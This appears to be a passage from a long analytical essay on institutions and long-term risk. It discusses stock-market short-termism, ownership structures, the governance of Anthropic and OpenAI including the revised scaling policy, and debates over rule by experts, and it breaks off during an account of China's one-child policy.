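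If this is right, managers who seem to be failing their owners are sometimes doing what the owners want. Making managers more patient would then not solve the larger problem, that owners receive only part of the benefit of research. Safety research probably suffers more than most, because a company usually has to deduct its cost from profits immediately, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders who might otherwise have been harmed. However, Terry did not study safety research separately.

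In 2015, Budish, Roin and Williams found a similar bias in cancer research, where private companies invest too little in drugs that take longer to test. Researchers can often test a drug for advanced cancer fairly quickly, because many of the patients will not live long without an effective treatment. A trial of a drug that treats early cancer or prevents it may have to run for many years to show whether the drug saves lives.

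Either short-sighted managers or patent law could explain the pattern. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, and the patent normally lasts 20 years from the application. A longer trial therefore leaves less time to sell the drug without competition, so even a perfectly patient company would prefer a shorter one. Companies invested more where regulators accepted earlier signs of success instead of survival data, as regulators do for some blood cancers. In this case, changing the rules could lead companies to plan further ahead even if their managers and investors became no more patient.

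The legal scholar Mark Roe argues in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018) that critics have greatly exaggerated the harm from stock market pressure. If this pressure were crippling the US economy, R&D should have declined as investors traded shares more often and activist shareholders demanded quick results, but it has not. Investment in buildings and equipment did fall, but it also fell in rich countries where companies depend much less on stock markets. Companies spent heavily buying back their own shares after the 2008 financial crisis, but they also borrowed more and ended up with more cash. Investors have also been willing to buy shares in young, unprofitable technology companies.

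Roe and Terry disagree less than they seem to. Roe accepts that research might have grown even faster without pressure from the stock market, and a loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be very hard to detect in national statistics. Their work suggests that this pressure does reduce long-term investment, but only modestly. That is little reassurance about dangerous technology, though, because investors patient enough about profits to fund an unprofitable company for ten years can help it build something dangerous sooner.

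### Patient and impatient owners

Companies also affect how far ahead governments can plan, because organised businesses are among the groups that resist policies with costs now and benefits later. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) attributes some of this resistance to who owns the company. Climate policy makes a polluting company spend money now on cleaner equipment and new products. The company may later benefit from lower energy bills or new markets, and in some industries it may not survive unless it changes. Its managers can accept the spending only if the owners are willing to wait for the benefits.

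Impatient shareholders sell when quarterly profits disappoint, which lowers the share price and puts the managers' pay and jobs at risk. Families and charitable foundations tend to be more patient, as do investors with a very large stake, who have reason to find out whether a bad quarter reflects poor management or a sensible investment.

Finnegan and Meckling tested this on US companies in polluting industries from 2012 to 2020. Companies often disguise their views on climate policy, so the researchers looked at political donations. They scored each company by the percentage of its donations to the two main parties that went to the Republicans, who opposed most climate policy in those years. The sample had 744 donors and nearly 12,000 companies that gave nothing, which scored zero, so the average score was 1.19 out of 100.

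Publicly traded companies scored 0.9 points higher than similar private companies. Companies with a shareholder who owned more than 25% scored about 1 point lower than those without one, and this difference was more than ten times as large among publicly traded companies as among private ones. Companies that paid out more in dividends and share buybacks, relative to their assets, also scored higher.

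Actively managed funds, whose managers choose which shares to buy and are under pressure from clients to perform every quarter, fit the theory, since companies in which they held larger stakes opposed climate policy more. More surprisingly, so did companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes. These three firms run most of the "passive" funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list and can't sell one because its profits disappoint. They are the clearest example of owners who should worry about damage to the wider economy, so the result is evidence against the hope that passive funds will restrain a company whose project endangers everyone else.

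These results are correlations, and donations are a crude measure of climate policy views. A company might support Republicans because it wants lower taxes. One that gives only to Democrats gets the same score as one that gives nothing, so the score may partly reflect whether a company donates at all. Finnegan and Meckling repeated the analysis using lobbying expenditure and membership of coalitions against climate policy, and separately adjusted for how much each company donated. They found the same pattern each time. But they had no good data on profits, and they could not rule out that private owners care more about the climate.

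Ownership made little difference among fossil fuel companies. Finnegan and Meckling suggest that managers there see climate policy as a threat to the whole business, whoever owns it. A patient owner of an oil field may even have more to lose from climate policy than an impatient one, because the patient owner expects to collect the later profits. Long-term ownership is most likely to help when the company can eventually profit from the safer course. This limits what companies can achieve by choosing their owners carefully, including the AI companies that have adopted special ownership structures to protect long-term aims.

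### The US proposal for half-yearly reporting

In September 2025, President Donald Trump called for US companies to report their results every six months instead of every three, so that managers could concentrate on the long term. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed an optional version on 5 May 2026. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let a company file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, along with its annual report. US companies previously filed half-yearly reports from 1955 until 1970.

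The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. The public had until July to comment, and the SEC received many responses. In its 23 November review, *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the SEC's main proposals in early 2027.

The case for letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter is partly about cost and choice. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, explain that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants to encourage companies to join the stock market and stay on it. Quarterly profits also reveal little about some companies, such as a biotechnology firm that has nothing to sell until its trials succeed. Supporters also argue that managers who face less frequent scrutiny will feel less pressure to protect short-term results. The SEC cites the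 2005 survey of 400 executives, in which 78% were willing to give up at least a little long-term value to keep reported profits smooth.

Evidence is mixed on whether less frequent reporting would help companies look further ahead. *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (Alquist and Lewis, 2026) reviews several studies of past changes in reporting frequency. Kraft and colleagues found that when US regulators made companies report more often, investment fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, which supports the SEC's proposal. But Kajüter and colleagues found no sign of short-sighted investment when Singapore required quarterly reports from companies above a certain size, although the requirement lowered the value of small firms by about 5%. Nallareddy and colleagues found no material effect on investment in the United Kingdom. When Britain made quarterly reports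 optional in 2014, only about 9% of companies stopped publishing them.

Opponents think the change could make investors more short-sighted. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large US pension funds, argues that investors who receive less information will spend more effort guessing how a company is doing, and that share prices will swing more as a result. It also points out that a company that switched would save only about $198,000 a year by the SEC's own estimate.

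Alquist and Lewis, who wrote for a hedge fund association whose members have an interest in frequent company data, add that investors might demand a higher return from companies that disclose less. They calculate that a rise of 0.05 percentage points in that return would cost shareholders between $94 billion and $177 billion, but they do not show that the rise would be that large. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that a group of Wharton professors also concluded that the SEC had overstated the benefits of semi-annual reporting and understated the harms.

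Both sides may be exaggerating how much would change. The pressure on managers comes mainly from profit announcements and analysts' forecasts, which are separate from the official quarterly filing. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that stop filing quarterly to keep publishing quarterly figures, at least at first. If they do, managers will have much the same reason as before to cut research to meet a forecast.

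The SEC itself thinks the change is less likely to affect investments that should pay off in five or ten years, and suggests that executives' pay and companies' profit guidance to investors may matter more. Many dangers from new technology are further away than that. The rule might also be short-lived. A&O Shearman notes that the current administration is entering its final two years, and that after recent changes of president nobody can be confident the SEC's reforms will survive.

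## Company charters and trusts meant to protect long-term aims

A company that develops advanced AI has to raise billions of dollars from investors, but its founders may also want it to turn down profitable work that could endanger other people. Investors who expect the company to give up a tenth of its future profits should pay about a tenth less for its shares, which leaves it less money to compete with. Investors who expect no sacrifice will pay the full price and object when the company makes one. The founders need a promise that will hold even when refusing a profit becomes very expensive, but that won't scare investors away.

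In the US, a company can write a public purpose into its legal form by becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, this duty gives directors some protection from shareholders who sue over lost profits. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue directors for neglecting the purpose, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one.

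Founders can instead keep control themselves through special shares that carry extra votes. These shares protect a long-term plan from impatient investors, whether or not the plan is good for anyone else. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue.

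A third device gives an outside guardian, such as a foundation or trust, the power to choose directors. The guardian does not have to own much of the company or have any financial interest in it.

### Foundation-owned companies in Europe

Foundations have controlled large European companies for more than a century. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up a foundation in 1889 that came to own the German optics company Carl Zeiss. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but about three-quarters of the votes. No one can buy the foundation, and it has no heirs who might want to sell its shares.

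In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. This fits the evidence that patient owners give managers more time. The comparison doesn't prove that foundation ownership caused the differences, because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already stable and profitable.

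A company can also survive for a long time without protecting outsiders. A charitable foundation owns most of the German engineering company Bosch, which supplied engine-control units to carmakers that cheated on diesel emissions tests. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for supervisory failures. Having a patient owner had not prevented Bosch from contributing to harm, mainly to people who breathed the exhaust.

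*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives a reason to expect little guidance for AI companies from Bosch and Novo Nordisk. Bosch has no outside investors of the usual kind to disappoint. Novo Nordisk has many, but their interests align closely with its foundation's mission because the company's success funds the foundation's grants. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a competitor, the foundation pushed for faster changes to the board than the directors wanted, and the chair and six others left. An AI company's guardian may instead have to hold back a product that is selling well.

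### Anthropic's structure at its stock market listing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, combines all three devices. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors balance profit against the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company considered this form insufficient because it doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them an incentive to serve the public's interests.

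Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, its prospectus (the document describing the offering to investors) set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share; together 49.9% on general matters |
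| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | No general vote |

Under the prospectus, as described in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust alone elects and removes the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to the other directors. On a board of seven, the trust would fill at least four seats and the founders could decide the remaining three. Other accounts of the listing can be less clear and leave the impression that the founders control everything. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (Legal 500, 2026), for example, describes the founders' share as carrying 50.1%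 of the vote on everything put to stockholders, although it adds that the trust picks the board.

A trust can hold the right to fill most of a board's authorised seats without having appointed most of the sitting directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by its trust had become a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pointed out that one of them, Jay Kreps, left in May. By Kingston's count, the board then had three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders. Kingston also suspected that the company had counted Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, as one of the trust's appointees. If so, the trust's majority depended on someone who helps run the company, though the trustees could have replaced her.

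The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, without first appointing directors willing to do it. They also have limited influence over how the company searches for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on that committee.

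Anthropic's trust may also be weak at foresight. It is meant to have five members, but Kingston counted three before the listing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Kingston thought they could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but had less expertise in how people might lose control of AI. Outsiders cannot easily correct this, because the trust chooses its own new members, as it did with Bernanke.

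According to The Legal 500, the founders' special share did not appear in the first draft of the prospectus and has no expiry date. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes. Once most of the founders have left and the share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

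Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express reports that each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering and kept around 240 million. At the offer price of $83, each founder received about $280 million and kept shares worth nearly $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, or about $16 billion each at that price. The pledge weakens their personal motive to put profit first, but they still have a reason to want the shares to do well, since a higher price would increase their donations.

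### How shareholders could remove the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It calls this a "failsafe" for investors. The required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

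*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also pointed out that the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, was more reassuring. On that reading, the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers in the meantime.

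Both accounts could be correct, because a charter can protect the powers attached to a share while a separate agreement lets stockholders change who holds the share or what the holder may do with it. Anthropic has planned for the Class T stock ending up with someone who isn't bound by its mission. In that case, according to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. Those rules are weaker protection, because Anthropic had considered them insufficient without a trust.

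The founders' share may also have changed who can use the failsafe. Each of the seven founders has ordinary shares that carry 1.6% of the total vote, so with the special share they control about 61% together. The failsafe was meant to protect investors from the trustees, but if its votes are counted in the same way as those for other decisions, it would mostly protect the founders. Outside investors couldn't remove the trust without the founders' help, while the founders would need only limited outside support to reach a two-thirds majority.

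### OpenAI before and after its restructuring

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a profit-making arm to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled that arm and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. In November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him.

OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion when its board dismissed Altman. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed the board to bring him back, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable equity. Altman returned after five days, and all but one of the original directors eventually left. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company if its staff left for Microsoft and investors stopped paying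 for its computers.

Worried clients and investors asked Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. Anthropic's trustees choose the directors but let them run the company, so a sudden dismissal is less likely. But Anthropic also depends on employees who own shares and on large technology companies that supply money and computing power. If its directors made a very costly decision, they could face similar pressure.

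In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, did not oppose the change once OpenAI had accepted conditions. Under these conditions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. Public officials with no financial stake in the company have a legal right to enforce the conditions. However, the two boards began with almost the same members, so the foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves.

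Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over its turn towards profit. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, after former board members testified that Altman had misled them. The restructured company has therefore survived its best-known legal challenge, and the foundation still controls it. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, argues that the restructuring did not solve the underlying problem.

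### Guardians who override investors

Most critics expect the guardians of a company's mission to do too little, giving way when the company constantly needs money and must please investors, partners and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they argue that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can pay guardians according to how much they benefit humanity, because that benefit can't be measured the way profit can. If investors can't replace them either, guardians are free to act on their own view of the mission, even when they are wrong about what will advance it.

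The main precedent is Unilever's purchase of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever accepted an independent board whose members chose their own successors. The board could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. Then in July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence.

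Several US states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts in response, and lawsuits followed in two countries. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The board's attempt to stop the sales made them harder to stop, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

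Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose. They see this again at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman nearly destroyed the company. He returned stronger, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with it. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's failsafe may help explain why it has avoided a similar crisis, though they accept that a guardian whom investors can fire is less able to protect the public. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

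The best reply is that these guardians failed because they had too little power. Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations, which let it work around the board. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the staff. A guardian that can veto decisions but doesn't control money or staff may well provoke a fight and lose it. On this view, guardians need more practical power, such as a cash reserve that could fund the company through a pause, or employees whose pay doesn't depend on the share price.

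Fried and Reiter accept that losses to investors are not in themselves evidence of failure, and they don't claim that guardians whom investors can't remove are bad for society. The project in the earlier example would earn a company $1.5 billion on average but cost society $8 billion, so a guardian would be right to cancel it even though this would harm investors. Fried and Reiter also have only two cases of guardians whom investors could not remove, and one of those arrangements worked quietly for two decades.

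The reply is persuasive about why the guardians lost, but it doesn't show that they had chosen well. More power would have made the Ben & Jerry's board more effective whether its decision was wise or foolish. A stronger guardian therefore needs someone to check its judgement, and investors are a poor choice when the guardian exists to restrain them. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect because two attorneys general can intervene, if they have the expertise and the will.

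### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Charters and trusts establish who makes a decision but usually leave open what they should decide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models, much as biologists use stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. Under the policy, the company would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

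In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The safeguards added cost and work, but the company could still release the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety, whose targets it described as public goals rather than firm commitments. It also said it would delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. A company loses least by pausing when it has a lead, so this commitment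 is much easier to keep than the old one.

Anthropic's reasons were that tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

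This is arguably learning, although changing how to measure a danger is different from dropping the promise to stop when the danger is too great. The 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, had warned that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. Collingridge's dilemma also implies that a company should revise rules it wrote before it understood the technology.

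Anthropic also had more money to lose by stopping. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates alone can't show that it did. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the company's defence describes the problem without answering it. Investors had just put in $30 billion and expected rapid growth, so a pause would have undermined the growth prospects that justified the price they paid. The same article reports a warning that other developers, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, may weaken theirs too.

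The trust did not prevent the change. Under the earlier policy, the board could approve revisions after consulting the trustees, and directors appointed by the trust did not become a majority until two months later. If they had already held a majority, they might have resisted the change, or they might have accepted the argument about competitors, which applies even if nobody is greedy. Fried and Reiter similarly argue about guardians in general that when one company gives up a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, companies without guardians will rush to take it.

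## The argument against rule by scientists

Politicians depend on voters and company directors depend on investors, and both pressures can shorten their time horizons. Scientists with secure jobs at universities or public laboratories face less of either, and they are often the first to notice that a technology is dangerous. Technocracy, a system in which such experts decide which technologies society should allow, can therefore seem sensible.

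Most countries already use scientists in weaker roles. An adviser tells ministers what a new pathogen is likely to do, and the ministers can ignore the advice. An expert agency can make binding decisions, but only on matters a legislature has delegated to it and can take back. Finland's nuclear regulator, for example, judged whether the Olkiluoto repository met the safety requirements, but the government had approved the plan beforehand and later granted the licence. In a technocracy, the experts would also choose the aims, and no outsider could easily overrule them.

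Epistocracy is the broader idea that people who know more about politics should have more political power. Those people might be millions of ordinary voters. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes, which would have made Britain more epistocratic without putting any scientists in government.

### From Plato to the technocracy movement

Plato's *Republic* describes a city ruled by philosophers who have trained for decades. In the early 19th century, the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon wanted scientists and industrialists to direct society. The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought that businesspeople ran industry for profit without understanding it. In essays published from 1919, he proposed that a "soviet of technicians" take over.

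Supporters of rule by experts have had trouble recognising an expert. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* describes how Veblen's associate Howard Scott turned the idea into a popular movement during the Great Depression. The movement wanted to abolish political parties, put boards of technical experts in charge of industry and replace money with energy vouchers. Newspapers made Scott famous in 1932, then began to question his thin credentials. A rambling speech to 400 of New York's elite in January 1933 ruined his reputation. His movement kept many followers for some years, but few of them were scientists or engineers.

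Few people call themselves technocrats now, but some still argue for giving experts or well-informed citizens more power. The R Street Institute's *Reviving Expertise in a Populist Age* discusses two examples, Parag Khanna's *Technocracy in America* (2017) and the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy*.

### The case in three premises

The case for letting scientists decide about technological risk goes roughly as follows:

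1. Scientists know more than anyone else about the risks of technology.
2. People who know more about a subject make better decisions about it.
3. People who make better decisions should have authority over everyone else.

The first premise is often true within a scientist's own field, but that field is usually narrow. A virologist may know better than anyone how a mutation affects a virus's ability to spread. Deciding whether a laboratory should create that mutation also requires estimating how often staff break safety rules, whether terrorists could copy the work, and whether a ban would drive it abroad. Virologists have no special knowledge of these things. Collingridge's dilemma is most severe when harm depends on how people use a general capability, which is also when technical knowledge is least sufficient for the decision. A ruling council could add security analysts and sociologists,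 but then it is less clear why scientists in particular should rule.

The second premise leaves out value judgements. Two scientists can agree on how likely a technology is to do damage in 100 years, how bad the damage would be and how much it would cost to prevent, and still recommend opposite policies because they use different discount rates. They disagree about how much people alive now should give up for people who come later, and scientific training doesn't settle that question.

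In *The Technocrat's Dilemma*, published in The New Atlantis, Alexander Stern argues that officials who claim simply to "follow the science" hide such choices from the public. He thinks this also harms science, because people who dislike the policy start to distrust the research. Scientists also have their own interests, since a ban on a line of research would end some careers and a generous safety programme would fund others.

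Good decisions also depend on someone being able to correct bad ones. Voters can remove a minister whose policy has failed even if they don't understand why it failed. If authority rests on expertise, only other experts are qualified to say that a ruler has made a mistake, and they may have the same training, friends and blind spots. Removing a ruler can't undo an irreversible disaster, but it can end a cruel or useless precaution.

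### Estlund and the expert/boss fallacy

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he rejects the third premise. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Brennan gives the example of his sister-in-law, a dietitian, who knows better than he does what he should eat but has no right to force him to eat it.

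Coercion is easier to justify against a dangerous technology than against a bad diet, because the technology threatens other people, while the diet mostly harms the person who eats it. This shows that someone may restrain the people who develop the technology, but not that scientists should be the ones to do it.

In a 2006 debate on Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sympathetic to giving economists more power, Estlund argued that being right is not enough to give someone authority. If it were, he wrote, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule by finding out whether Catholicism was true. He thinks a claim to expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim, including people who are wrong about the policy. He doubts that any ranking of citizens by political wisdom would pass this test, because reasonable people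 could always suspect that the highly educated share some bias that nobody has yet thought to measure.

Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason to obey someone than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund accepted in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. A harder objection for Estlund is that reasonable people also disagree about majority rule, so a strict version of his test might leave no government with a right to govern.

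The test may well be too strict, but the third premise still needs some further reason why knowing best entitles a person to rule. *Authority and Expertise* raises a more practical difficulty. Obeying an expert helps people only if finding the expert and following the instructions is easier than working out the answer themselves. In a divided society, citizens will often have reason to trust different experts or none. The public can probably tell who knows how to seal a canister of nuclear waste. But eminent AI researchers disagree about how likely their technology is to cause a catastrophe, so a citizen would have to settle much of that argument before knowing whom to obey.

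The threat of extinction may justify emergency action by scientists, but it doesn't justify lasting rule by them, although some people may feel it does. If a bus driver falls asleep, any passenger may grab the wheel, but that doesn't make the passenger the driver for the next fifty years. Precautions against long-term risk have to last at least that long, and a government that people don't accept would have to maintain them by force or deception.

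### Brennan's defence of epistocracy

Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowledge does not give anyone a right to rule. In *Return of the Philosopher King*, he relies instead on his "anti-authority tenet", which allows others to reduce the political power of people who are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics in order to protect the innocent. Similarly, airline passengers can object to an untrained pilot without claiming the right to fly the plane.

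Brennan describes five forms of epistocracy. A country could let only competent citizens vote, or give them extra votes. It could choose voters by lottery and require them to complete exercises such as group deliberation before they vote. It could keep ordinary democracy but let an expert body veto laws. Or it could let everyone vote, test their political knowledge, and give more weight to those who score well, perhaps correcting for race, income and sex. In *Schleisser contra Brennan on Epistocracy, Sort Of*, Brennan (2016) named weighted voting as his favourite and doubted that "rule of experts" was a fair description of his view. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether epistocracy would work better than democracy, because no country has tried its most promising forms.

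Gunn (2019), in *Against Epistocracy*, replies that Brennan gives no good reason to think better-informed people would avoid errors as damaging as those of ordinary voters. People who know a lot about politics are often dogmatic, and social scientists disagree with one another. Psychologists have also found biased reasoning in nearly everyone, including experts.

Epistocracy also seems poorly suited to long-term risk. A test of political knowledge might include a question about which party controls the legislature, but a voter's answer would be poor evidence of how much they care about harm in 2100. In the American surveys on disaster prevention, voters were more far-sighted than their legislators believed, and taking votes away from some of them would not correct the legislators' mistake. The expert veto, the closest of the five to rule by scientists, would let experts block a reckless law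 but not pass the laws and budgets that most precautions need.

### Weyl, Alexander and what outsiders know

The economist Glen Weyl, who describes himself as an internal critic of technocracy, argues in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) that experts' formal models always leave something out, and that the gaps tend to reflect their builders' limited social experience. In the mid-20th century, for instance, economists tried to manage unemployment using its past relationship with inflation. Businesses noticed the policy and adjusted, and in the 1970s unemployment and inflation were both high. Weyl also thinks financial regulators missed the dangers before the 2008 crisis partly because they mixed with bankers and rarely met overstretched borrowers.

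Experts could add the missing factor to their next model, but Weyl expects that model to have gaps too. If the public can judge only final results, no one will find a gap until it causes a disaster, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Weyl wants experts to explain their plans in terms that outsiders can criticise, even if the plans must be simpler and less efficient.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Weyl in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He complains that critics of technocracy keep returning to the same few failures, such as Soviet collective farms and Brasília, the planned capital of Brazil. He offers compulsory vaccination and the desegregation of American schools as cases where educated elites overrode fierce local opposition and were right. He also points out that several of the people Weyl criticises were not technocrats by Weyl's own definition. Robert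 Moses, who built motorways through New York, had no training in planning, and Brasília's architect never tested his design against an alternative.

Alexander thinks the word "technocracy" mixes up several questions, including whether experts or the public decide, whether planners consult the people affected, and whether decisions follow fixed rules or personal judgement. For example, voters could support a plan to reorganise farming that ignores what farmers know. Fixed rules can protect people from biased experts. Alexander cites studies in which a simple formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did, and usually better than doctors who combined the formula with their own judgement.

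He is right that a list of disasters proves little, but the same is true of a list of successes. His examples also support expert advice and limited delegation more than rule by experts, because in both cases opponents could lawfully challenge the experts. The British Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853, then, after decades of protest, let parents with conscientious objections opt out in 1898. American judges ordered schools to desegregate under a constitution that elected politicians can amend.

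### Why many people accept independent central banks

Central bankers are unelected experts whose decisions about interest rates affect nearly everyone. The usual justification is a commitment problem. A government can cut interest rates before an election to create jobs, and the resulting inflation may not appear until after the vote. Businesses and workers expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance. A promise to keep inflation low is more believable when it comes from officials who don't need votes. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. Independence may not have caused the lower inflation, since a public that hates inflation may demand both.

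A "central bank" for dangerous technology has some appeal because precautions, like interest rate rises, bring their drawbacks before their benefits. But the Bank of England, which gained control of interest rates in 1997, works within tight limits. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the governor must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. The people who set the rate serve fixed terms and publish their votes. In an extreme economic emergency, the Treasury can give the Bank orders with Parliament's approval, and Parliament could take the power back by passing a new law.

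The experts therefore choose the means to an aim that elected politicians have set, and the public can check the result every month. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate in this way only when they can state a clear goal that society broadly agrees on. He also argued that they should keep for themselves the big choices about who gains and who loses. Central banks attract much more criticism when they go beyond those limits. Stern complains that the US Federal Reserve's rescue of banks in 2008 benefited an industry that pays economists well, and that the public heard little explanation beyond the phrase "too big to fail".

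Such limits would work for only some technological risks. A legislature can cap the radiation dose that a waste repository may cause, and inspectors can check the design against the cap. But nobody publishes a monthly figure for the risk of an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. If an agency bans a technology and no disaster follows, the public can't tell whether the agency saved many lives or banned something harmless.

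### China's one-child policy

China's one-child policy is the best-known case of scientists influencing a drastic response to a long-term danger, though scholars disagree about how much influence the scientists had. China was already limiting births by force in the 1970s. Whyte, Wang and Cai explain in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that the usual limit was two children in cities and three in the countryside. Average births per woman fell from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade.

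Song Jian designed guidance systems for missiles. He had studied in the Soviet Union and was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). Song and his colleagues approached population much as they would a missile's flight, by choosing a target and calculating the path to it. They borrowed from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that warned the world was heading for collapse. They decided that China, which had about a billion people, should aim for 700 million or fewer by around 2080. To reach that target, women would have to average close to one child each for decades. Song and an economist, Tian Xueyuan, warned that the population might otherwise reach 4.26 billion by 2080, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

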